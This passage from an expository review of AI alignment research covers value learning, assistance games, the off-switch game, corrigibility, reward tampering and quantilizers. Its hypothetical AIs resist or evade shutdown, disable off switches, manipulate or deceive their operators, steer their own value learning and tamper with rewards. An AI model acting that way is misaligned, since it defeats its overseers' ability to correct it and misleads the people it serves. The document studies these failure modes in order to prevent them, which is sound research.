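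Christiano still finds the approach particularly promising because researchers can already build systems that infer what users want and see where those systems fail. He also thinks simple assumptions about human mistakes work well enough in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In those harder tasks, an AI would be most useful where its decisions differed from those of human experts, and there it would have to know which of the experts' choices were mistakes.

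### Doing what the operator means

Soares describes a broader approach, which he calls "do what I mean". The AI marks part of its model of the world as the operator, uses explicit rules to extract the operator's preferences from that part, and rates outcomes by those preferences. Such an AI might work out for itself that its operator cares more about brains than about wind. It would need to keep track of the operator as its model of the world changed, which is a case of ontology identification. For example, it might at first represent the operator as a simple reward function and later as a body made of cells and atoms.

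Soares counts IRL as one version of this approach, but he argues that people's preferences can't always be expressed in terms of what they observe. Suppose an operator asks an AI to hide a friend who is in danger. The AI could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the money it saved on improving the operator's life. An operator who trusted the report would believe the friend was safe in both cases and might prefer what they observed in the second, where their own life was more comfortable, but they would be horrified if they knew what had happened. ARC's vault, where a camera still shows a diamond that a thief has taken, is a later example of the same problem.

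To avoid this, the AI would have to distinguish what the operator wants from what they believe. It would then recognize that the operator seemed satisfied only because they had a false belief about their friend. But it would be inferring both beliefs and desires from the same behavior, so even more explanations would fit that behavior.

The AI might also change what the operator wants. Suppose the operator asks for a cure for a disease, and the AI has a 30 percent chance of finding one. If it could persuade the operator to want only a cup of tea, it could almost certainly provide that. An AI that rated outcomes by what the operator ended up wanting would choose persuasion over medical research.

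Programmers can't solve this by forbidding the AI to influence the operator, because even a question meant to clarify an instruction influences the person who answers it. An AI told to use only the operator's present preferences would ignore later changes of mind, even those made for good reasons. To separate manipulation from ordinary influence, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates someone if it pushes them into situations where their choices serve their own reward function very badly. But an AI could apply this definition only if it already knew the person's reward function.

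### What people would want on reflection

Operators may not know what they want, especially if an AI will have a large influence on the future. Philosophers have proposed several standards for such cases. According to ideal advisor theories, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would recommend. John Rawls described a "reflective equilibrium", which people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

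In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this kind, called coherent extrapolated volition, for all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed. Bostrom calls the wider family of approaches "indirect normativity". The builders specify a way of answering moral questions and leave the AI to carry it out, so they don't have to settle those questions themselves.

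This approach is attractive because it need not make the builders' moral errors permanent. If they were wrong about the treatment of animals, for instance, better-informed versions of them might notice. But the builders still have to decide whose wishes count, what kinds of reflection are improvements and what to do when people continue to disagree. Soares cites early work on models of agents that are uncertain which utility function is true, and notes that these problems strongly resemble those of combining votes.

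An AI would also need to predict what people would conclude after long reflection. Simulating people as they think would take a lot of computation, and Soares warns that a very accurate simulation might itself be conscious. The AI could use less computation by searching for moral arguments that would bring the operators to a stable view they approved of afterward, but Soares thinks a powerful search of this kind might find arguments that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions.

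This is an example of Goodhart's Curse, with persuasiveness as the proxy for validity. In ordinary life, an argument that convinces intelligent, skeptical people is often valid, but a search for the most convincing arguments would also favor arguments that exploit weaknesses in how people think.

Labeled examples would not easily fix this. If the AI asked people which arguments are valid, they would label an invalid but extremely persuasive argument as valid. Soares sees the same difficulty in asking an AI to write a philosophical paper on consciousness that readers would find convincing. The problem is much smaller if the AI doesn't search so hard for arguments. People already learn from arguments that other people find, and a system that produced arguments of roughly that quality would probably do no more damage than an ordinary philosopher.

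### Is there a rule that leads from observations to values?

The complexity of value doesn't rule out a simple method of learning values. The information in human values must already be in human brains, so a short rule might specify how an AI could extract it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, claimed that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule of this kind, even in principle.

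He made the same claim about much smaller goals. His example was an AI that should develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. He saw no strong reason to think a rule for identifying such a task had to be complicated, but nobody had written one down.

One obstacle is that an AI can interfere with any signal people use to guide it. Suppose a homeowner presses a blue or red button to choose a house's color, and an AI gets a high score for painting the house to match the button pressed. If the AI has only red paint, it can get a better score by pressing the red button itself. People also make mistakes, particularly about complicated questions, and they may not notice that a plan has gone wrong until it is too late to intervene.

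Training an AI to discover the rule would create another problem. Yudkowsky saw no way to be confident that the AI's good behavior during development would continue afterward unless people could read and understand the rule it had learned.

Noisy-rational IRL is a fully specified rule for computing a reward function from behavior. It fails Yudkowsky's test because people aren't noisily rational and because the reward function may be wrong in new environments. Coherent extrapolated volition is a plausible description of what to aim for, but it doesn't include a procedure that a programmer could implement.

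Another possible response is that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. Sotala argues that a preference, as economists use the term, records only which option a person would choose, not why. It therefore can't represent someone who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Nor can an AI use it to work out how to extend people's values to new circumstances. For example, American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height, which would have let them forbid airplanes from crossing it. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. An AI that knew only that people had preferred the old rule would have had no basis for predicting that they would accept the new one.

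Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has found something rewarding, and that the brain records their value partly as good or bad feelings. This would explain how values spread to new things. For example, someone who has been assaulted on a street may come to fear the thought of walking there again. He emphasizes liking over wanting, since people can crave things they don't enjoy, but he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. His account describes what an AI should learn better than a list of choices does, but it doesn't explain how the AI would reliably learn it. An AI that aimed to produce good feelings could also produce them directly, as Hibbard's imagined system might.

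In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a common scale. They argue that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

This proposal would greatly reduce what an AI has to infer from behavior, because people would state many of the standards. But it doesn't provide the rule that Yudkowsky asked for, since people would have to agree on the standards and an AI would have to interpret them. A hospital's staff and patients might agree that its AI should respect patients' wishes, but the AI would still have to work out what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

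## Does it help if the AI is uncertain about its goal?

An AI that infers people's values will probably get some of them wrong, so it may be safer if it never treats its first inference as final. It could consider many possible goals at once, act cautiously where they conflict, and keep learning from what people say and do. Advocates of this approach hope that such an AI would also let people correct it, because it would learn something about its goal from each correction.

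Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent could learn what to value much as it learns facts. Armstrong writes the rule for such an agent as an extension of the formula for expected utility. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u P(u is right | w) · u(w)

Here u ranges over the possible utility functions. The agent scores each possible world by averaging the scores that these functions give it, weighted by how likely each function is to be right in that world. The weights can differ between a world where people say "yes" to a plan and one where they say "no", so the agent can learn from their answers.

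### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot's aim is always to maximize the person's reward. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Russell, a co-author, has since become the best-known advocate of this approach.

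In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching. An assistance game gives the person a reason to teach the robot. For example, suppose each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that considered every θ equally likely would infer that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the person has no strong preference. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

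### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a random draw by Nature. The person knows how much the act is worth, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

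Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot defers, an informed person allows the act when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, which yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by deferring.

In general, if the person always decides correctly, the gain from deferring over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

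gain = min{ E[value | good] · P(good), E[harm | bad] · P(bad) }

In the example these are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and shrinks further if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The last column of the table assumes the person is equally likely to misjudge a good act and a bad one.

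| Robot's probability that the act is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot should not defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Once the robot is certain that the act is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of a mistaken veto gives it a reason to disable the off switch. Sometimes people would want the switch disabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

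Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but were less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it had to decide which one to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

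### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Designers usually write a goal with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written goal as evidence about what its designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary score.

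The robot assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they expect the robot to be:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β · R)

Here R is the average true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written function, and β measures how good the designer is at this task. Because Alice's training environment has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains her choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore infers nothing about lava from her function.

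Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that going around is worth −1. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximized its average reward would drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the path with the best result in the worst case. It then compared −10 with −1 and went around.

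In simulated grids where lava made up 5 percent of the test map, this cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written function literally. It could avoid lava without a lava detector, using only 50 numbers that described each square. Both robots did worse when Alice's function scored a classifier's labels (dirt, grass or target) instead of the 50 numbers. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward function, based on the 50 numbers, that would produce the same behavior as hers, and work out how uncertain that reward function was.

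This caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be essential. Their method also requires that at least one of the reward functions the robot considers be reasonably close to the true one. If the robot could score terrain only by adding up amounts of red, green and blue, probably none of those functions would describe what Alice wants.

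### Recent progress

Planning in an assistance game is hard because the robot has to consider how its beliefs might change after each action the person could take. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used small grids with around ten or fewer possible goals. It extends the approach to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over many rounds. The methods are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best achievable performance. After n rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as n^(3/4), or as √n if the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links the person's actions to the assistant's policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round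 after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions that a robot can compute while it is working, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

These advances make assistance games more practical, but they don't show how to give a chatbot an explicit range of possible goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) points out that deep learning trains a network by reinforcing behavior that scores well, which leaves no obvious place for uncertainty about the goal. In a reply quoted in the post, Russell says he thinks the objection applies only to systems based on deep learning. He notes that AlphaZero, which plays board games, also uses an older method, searching through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepts this for games with exact rules,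 but says nobody knows how to make such a system pursue real paperclips rather than webcam images of them.

### When the target itself is wrong

Uncertainty helps an AI correct its goal only if the AI is trying to estimate the right thing. The builders of a learning AI tell it to estimate a formal target, T, which they hope equals the true values, V. For example, they might define T as whatever a certain analysis of human brains would identify as people's desires. U is the AI's current estimate of T.

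As the AI learns more, U gets closer to T, which gradually removes the errors caused by not knowing enough about T. But if T differs from V, more evidence about T will not reveal the difference. Arbital argues that a powerful search would then find places where T is higher than V, so Goodhart's Curse would apply to the builders' definition of the target.

The AI could try to avoid options whose scores are uncertain. Like Bayesian shrinkage, this works only if the AI knows which scores to distrust. Its uncertainty is about the difference between U and T, but the difference between U and V is what harms people. A wide search will tend to find options where the AI is confident about T but T is wrong.

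In Yudkowsky's example, the builders define T in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is very uncertain about T. It does know that brains produce behavior, so it treats what people say as evidence about T and heeds a warning that killing the cat would be bad.

Later the AI scans a brain in molecular detail and learns everything that T depends on. Under the builders' definition, the best outcome is giving people heroin, because that is what their brains most want. People shout "stop!", but the AI learns nothing new about T from this. This is the last row of the off-switch game's table, where a veto can only lower the AI's score. T was wrong from the beginning, and the AI's uncertainty about it protected people only until the scan.

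### Fully updated deference

An AI might stop deferring to people well before it has learned everything, which Yudkowsky calls "the problem of fully updated deference" in *updated deference*. If the AI defers because people know more about its target, it could often do even better by learning what they know and then acting without them.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that considers only three goals possible: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two goals are equally likely. If each goal is worthless by the other's standard, choosing one will achieve half of what is possible on average. Letting people switch it off would be better than guessing if they would then achieve, say, 60 percent of what is possible by the correct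 standard. But the AI could achieve nearly 100 percent by resisting shutdown, finding out which goal is correct and pursuing it.

If the AI expects to learn the answer, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. It also has a reason to stop people from changing T itself, since a different target would lead it to pursue different outcomes.

If programmers make the AI's uncertainty permanent, so that no observation can reduce it, the AI can't learn about its target from people's behavior and again has no reason to listen when people shout "stop!" It would maximize its average score over the remaining goals, perhaps by filling the universe with half paperclips and half staples. An extremely risk-averse AI might avoid this, but it might also never act, because nearly every action would be terrible by some possible standard. Its programmers would then be tempted to remove the caution in cases that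 seemed safe, and a powerful search could exploit any mistake about which cases were safe.

Between these extremes, uncertainty can still be useful. An AI that learns mainly by asking people would stay uncertain for a long time and would gain from deferring to them during that time. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for an AI that can learn about its goal without people's cooperation and is capable enough to resist them.

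### Would the AI rule out the right goal?

Russell replies that the AI in the paperclip story becomes certain of a terrible goal only because its prior gives every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would ask permission, act cautiously and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that under any learning rule people now know how to write, its average estimate would then be far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected.

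A broad prior over goals makes the AI less likely to become confident in the wrong one, but doesn't prevent it. The AI also needs a rule that relates goals to behavior, because behavior alone doesn't identify people's preferences. If the rule treats every craving as a desire, then more data about addicts will make the AI more confident that people want heroin, even if its prior included the right goal.

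Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. Suppose the prior excludes people's true goal but includes a similar one, and pursuing it would give them 99.9 percent of the value of pursuing the true one. They would probably still be far better off than without the AI. This is true, but it assumes that the loss is small. In the models of omitted values, the loss is often small when the goal's weights are slightly wrong, but it can be much larger when the goal leaves out one valuable thing.

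Russell also replies that learning values is easier than writing them down, just as writing a method for finding square roots is easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be simpler than human values. But an AI with a correct rule would eventually do what people want without deferring to them. People need it to defer when the rule is wrong, and in that case it may stop deferring once it has learned enough.

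Armstrong has argued that an agent can allow for Goodhart effects if it knows how its goal may be wrong. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources and thinks people value only music, with probability 0.6, or only gardens, with probability 0.4. If value rises in direct proportion to resources, the AI will spend everything on music. If its builders tell it that value rises with the square root of resources, it will spend about 6.9 units on music and 3.1 on gardens. Knowing about diminishing returns leads it to split its resources even though it still doesn't know which goal is right. But if people also value friendship and the AI has never considered this possibility, it will spend nothing on friendship.

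### Errors the AI doesn't suspect

An AI is corrigible if it doesn't resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make an AI incorrigible even if it is uncertain about its goal. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The AI learns about θ from people's instructions. But in 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

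The faulty AI estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever people tell it. θ is 1 in only 5 percent of cases, but the action then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even with the best possible instructions, the average is about −1. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI still assigns a higher expected value to continuing.

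Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that makes the AI obey the shutdown command. People can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, so the average result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works only if the AI can't avoid situations where people can shut it down. If the faulty AI can reach its goal while avoiding them, it does, and the average result is negative again.

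The AI in these games had the correct probabilities for θ, but its formula was wrong and it had no uncertainty about the formula. Carey argues that for uncertainty alone to make an AI corrigible, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that this is computationally unrealistic. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that people have checked. His numbers are invented, so they don't show how common such errors would be, but a shutdown button is most important when something else has already gone wrong.

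According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug in an AI. If the person is mistaken and the AI is right, ignoring the command helps the person. But an AI with a sign error would also conclude that the person was mistaken, and it would have no internal evidence that it was wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will shut down appropriately under four conditions, including that the AI knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.

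### Gaining by steering the learning process

An agent that is still learning values already has some, and these may give it a reason to interfere with its own learning. Soares described an agent that removes its learning mechanism because further labels would stop it from building animatronic figures. Programmers could try to protect that code, but he thinks they could hardly trust the protection once the system could understand and modify itself.

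Armstrong calls a related problem "motivated value selection". An agent that learns by asking questions could choose people who will give convenient answers, or wait to ask until people are tired. His main example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers both equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

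Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which give half a point to each cake and half a point to each death. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects to make one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability, worth 0.5 or 1.5, for an average of 1. So it doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each possible future by the values the agent would have learned there. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

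A subtler version of the problem remains. Suppose the agent can already predict that people will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant would still be worth 1.5. Armstrong's solution is a rule that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that can predict what it will come to value should value it already:

E[P(u is right | h) after action a] = P(u is right | h) now

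This rule must hold for every possible utility function u, action a and fact h. If the agent knows that people will say "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent and suspects that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

He therefore also proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from u to v, it receives a compensating constant, so that afterward it maximizes

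v − E[v if the switch happens] + E[u if it does not]

For example, if the AI expects 10 points from keeping u and 3 from adopting v, its score after the switch is v − 3 + 10, which also averages 10. It therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing the switch, and it pursues u fully before the switch and v fully afterward.

But an indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that lets people change its values. Armstrong notes that such an agent might dismantle its own off switch for raw materials. In Carey's games, an agent with a simple version of indifference avoids the shutdown button whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

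*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit for agents that maximize the total of a single reward. No single reward function can satisfy all five of the paper's criteria for corrigibility, which come from Soares and his colleagues, in every environment that has both a shutdown action and a tampering action. In these environments, shutdown yields zero reward forever, and tampering permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. A particular system might still be corrigible if it could not tamper with its rewards, and the theorem does not cover agents that keep several objectives separate.

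## Can an AI act well without seeking the highest-scoring plan?

If nobody can get an AI's goal exactly right, developers could instead change how the AI pursues it. A slightly wrong goal does the most harm when the AI searches for the highest-scoring plan. It might do less harm if the AI searched less hard, stayed closer to what people normally do, or left most of the world alone. Telling the AI to accept any plan that is good enough doesn't achieve this, because an extreme plan can also be good enough. More recent proposals specify more precisely which plan the AI should take.

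### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a distribution of actions. The distribution might cover the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. Suppose an AI answers a company's letters, and the distribution describes what a good clerk might write. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent would in effect rank 10,000 possible replies by score and send one of the best 100 at random.

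Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the rule formally. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its score U and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then takes each of these actions with probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q

and never takes the others. (An action that falls across the cutoff gets only the part of its probability that fits.) With q = 1 the agent simply imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer among the actions in that distribution.

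No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, and this limits the damage from a wrong score. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does but U leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Then:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_D[c]

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million actions drawn from that distribution leads to disaster, and the agent's score ranks all the disastrous actions at the top. A maximizer would cause a disaster on its first choice. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one with each choice, and at most about a 10 percent chance of causing any over a thousand independent choices.

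This works even if nobody knows what the hidden harm is. Taylor also proved that no other rule does better when people know only the average harm of the trusted distribution. All of that harm could come from a single unknown action, so an agent can be sure of keeping its expected harm within 1/q times the average only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. Under that restriction, it gets the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as they are allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

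The railway switches in Cross and colleagues' model show how the choice of q matters. People value sending both trains straight at 0.9, delaying one train at 0.7 and delaying the other at 0.4. They value a crash at 0, but the agent scores it at 1. Suppose human signallers send both trains straight 80 percent of the time, delay each train about 10 percent of the time and cause a crash once in a million times.

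| Fraction q | Chance of a crash | Agent's average score | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 1.00 | 0 |

A moderate quantilizer does better than both the signallers and a maximizer. But the agent's score keeps rising as q falls, so a developer who watched only the score would have a reason to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, criticizes quantilizers for this, describing the level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

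Cross and colleagues present their results as a reason to build quantilizers and other systems with limited optimization. Their theorems concern what happens as optimization grows without limit, so they support having some limit but don't help developers decide where to set it.

### What the guarantee depends on

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution that is actually safe. To be 95 percent confident that a distribution leads to disaster less than once in a million actions, testers would have to observe about 3 million actions without a disaster. To get such a distribution, developers would usually have to train a model to imitate people, and small errors in the model could make rare disasters many times more common. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

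The rule also limits how much good the AI can do. If one in a billion of the plans researchers would propose cures a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of picking a plan that works. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. The distribution has to be good enough that a random action from its top 1 percent will probably solve the problem, yet safe enough that a random action from the whole distribution does no harm. Such a distribution is plausible for answering letters, but much less plausible for tasks at which people nearly always fail.

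The protection weakens if the AI applies the rule separately at each step of a long task. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, and a person would take each one once in a thousand times. A person would cause the disaster once in 10^15 attempts. An AI that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could take each unusual action up to 10 percent of the time, and so cause the disaster once in 100,000 attempts. Applying the rule to complete plans instead would restore the original limit, but the AI could then make a good plan only 100 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps, where the hidden harm is an unknown penalty at each step. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for computing such a policy, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

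Quantilization's guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of a clerk's letters do 1,000 units of unnoticed good, because they keep an important customer, and the other half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm, so that on average the clerk does no harm. If the harmful letters all score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 sends only those and loses 1,000 units every time. Carey proves that if the unnoticed benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, quantilization has no guarantee and only imitation does. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing.

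Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulations. In one, a hopping robot received a score for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball agent could trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task, and they beat the maximizing agents on all three. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are better evidence of how hard quantilizers are to build than of whether the theorem holds.

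Researchers also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI's announcement says a quantilizer would avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is a bizarre action in its trusted distribution. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both can be right, because the protection depends entirely on how rare such actions are in the distribution. Writing an optimization program would be rare for a quantilizer that imitates a shopkeeper but might be routine for one that imitates software engineers.

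### Limits on selection and training

Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is close to a quantilizer. A comment on the quantilizer post *Explained Simply* recommends best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. It has a similar guarantee, because an answer can be chosen only if the model writes it. If the model writes a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that it appears among n answers is at most n · p. Picking the best of 100 therefore makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as in a single sample, which matches the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

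The same comment compares quantilizers with the KL penalty in RLHF, but the two differ in how they limit rare answers. KL divergence is an average over all answers, so a model can make one rare answer far more common while its KL divergence stays small. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from its trusted distribution. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000 times. Another model with the same KL divergence could cause it about 38 percent of the time.

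Whether training would produce such a model depends on the scores. If extremely high scores are possible, even a tiny KL divergence leaves room for them, as Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed scores. If every score lies between 0 and M, the penalty does give a limit like a quantilizer's. The model that best balances the score against a penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

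D(a) · e^(U(a)/β)

so no answer becomes more than e^(M/β) times as likely as before. With M = 4.6 and β = 1 this factor is about 100, but halving β raises it to about 10,000. Real training only approximates this ideal model.

A KL penalty also measures how much a model's behavior has changed regardless of how much the change matters. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files with a command that engineers use every day. If the starting model often used the command too, the penalty is small. In practice, the penalty doesn't reliably prevent over-optimization either. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with judges that didn't reason, the gold grades collapsed with or without a KL penalty.

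Developers can also stop the search early. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an ad hoc form of mild optimization, in which a system pursues its goal without trying harder than necessary. Machine-learning engineers already stop training early so that a model doesn't fit its training data too closely. Designers of chess games limit how far ahead the program looks because the real goal, to challenge the player but not too much, would be hard to write down.

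Stopping early limits how much search occurs, but doesn't by itself guarantee anything about a particular action. The right moment to stop depends on the error in the score. In the medical training that *Rubric Dropout* describes, stopping at the peak of the gold score would have avoided the later loss. With Wang's weak mathematics judges, it would have been best to stop almost immediately. Developers can find the peak only if they have a second measure of quality that the model hasn't also learned to fool.

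A capable agent might get around a limit on its own computation by using other computers. Taylor and colleagues therefore think that limiting a system's abilities would be much simpler if researchers first learned to build systems with no incentive to acquire more resources.

### Staying close to known examples

Developers could limit where an AI searches instead of how hard it searches, as Taylor and colleagues' conservative concepts would do. An AI that makes screwdrivers would consider only objects close to the examples people gave it. It would exclude tiny screwdrivers, for example, even though they are cheap to make and fit the simplest definition of a screwdriver.

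Such a concept is hard to build without creating new loopholes. One method trains a second system to tell the AI's products from the original screwdrivers, and rewards the AI for products that pass as originals. But the second system might reject every product because the AI doesn't have the exact shade of paint used on the originals. Another method compares objects only on their most important features, which a neural network could learn. The network may then accept bizarre objects that match on those features. Arbital makes the general point that a powerful search could exploit any flaw in the definition of a conservative boundary.

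A pessimistic AI handles unfamiliar options differently. It may consider them, but it ranks each one by a low estimate of its value. If L(x) is never higher than the true value V(x), and the AI picks the option x* with the highest L, then

V(x*) ≥ L(x*) ≥ L(x) for every option x

The chosen option is therefore worth at least as much as the highest value guaranteed by any option. In Arbital's example of ten actions, subtracting two standard deviations of error from each estimate would cut the chance of choosing a bad action from about 90 percent to about 5 percent.

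*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes pessimism for best-of-n sampling. In its model, answers vary along several normally distributed features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. No selection method can beat picking the truly best of the n answers, whose reward averages about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large. The actual averages are about 2.5 for 100 answers and 3.9 for 10,000. The paper proves that correctly chosen pessimism does strictly better than ordinary best-of-n sampling.

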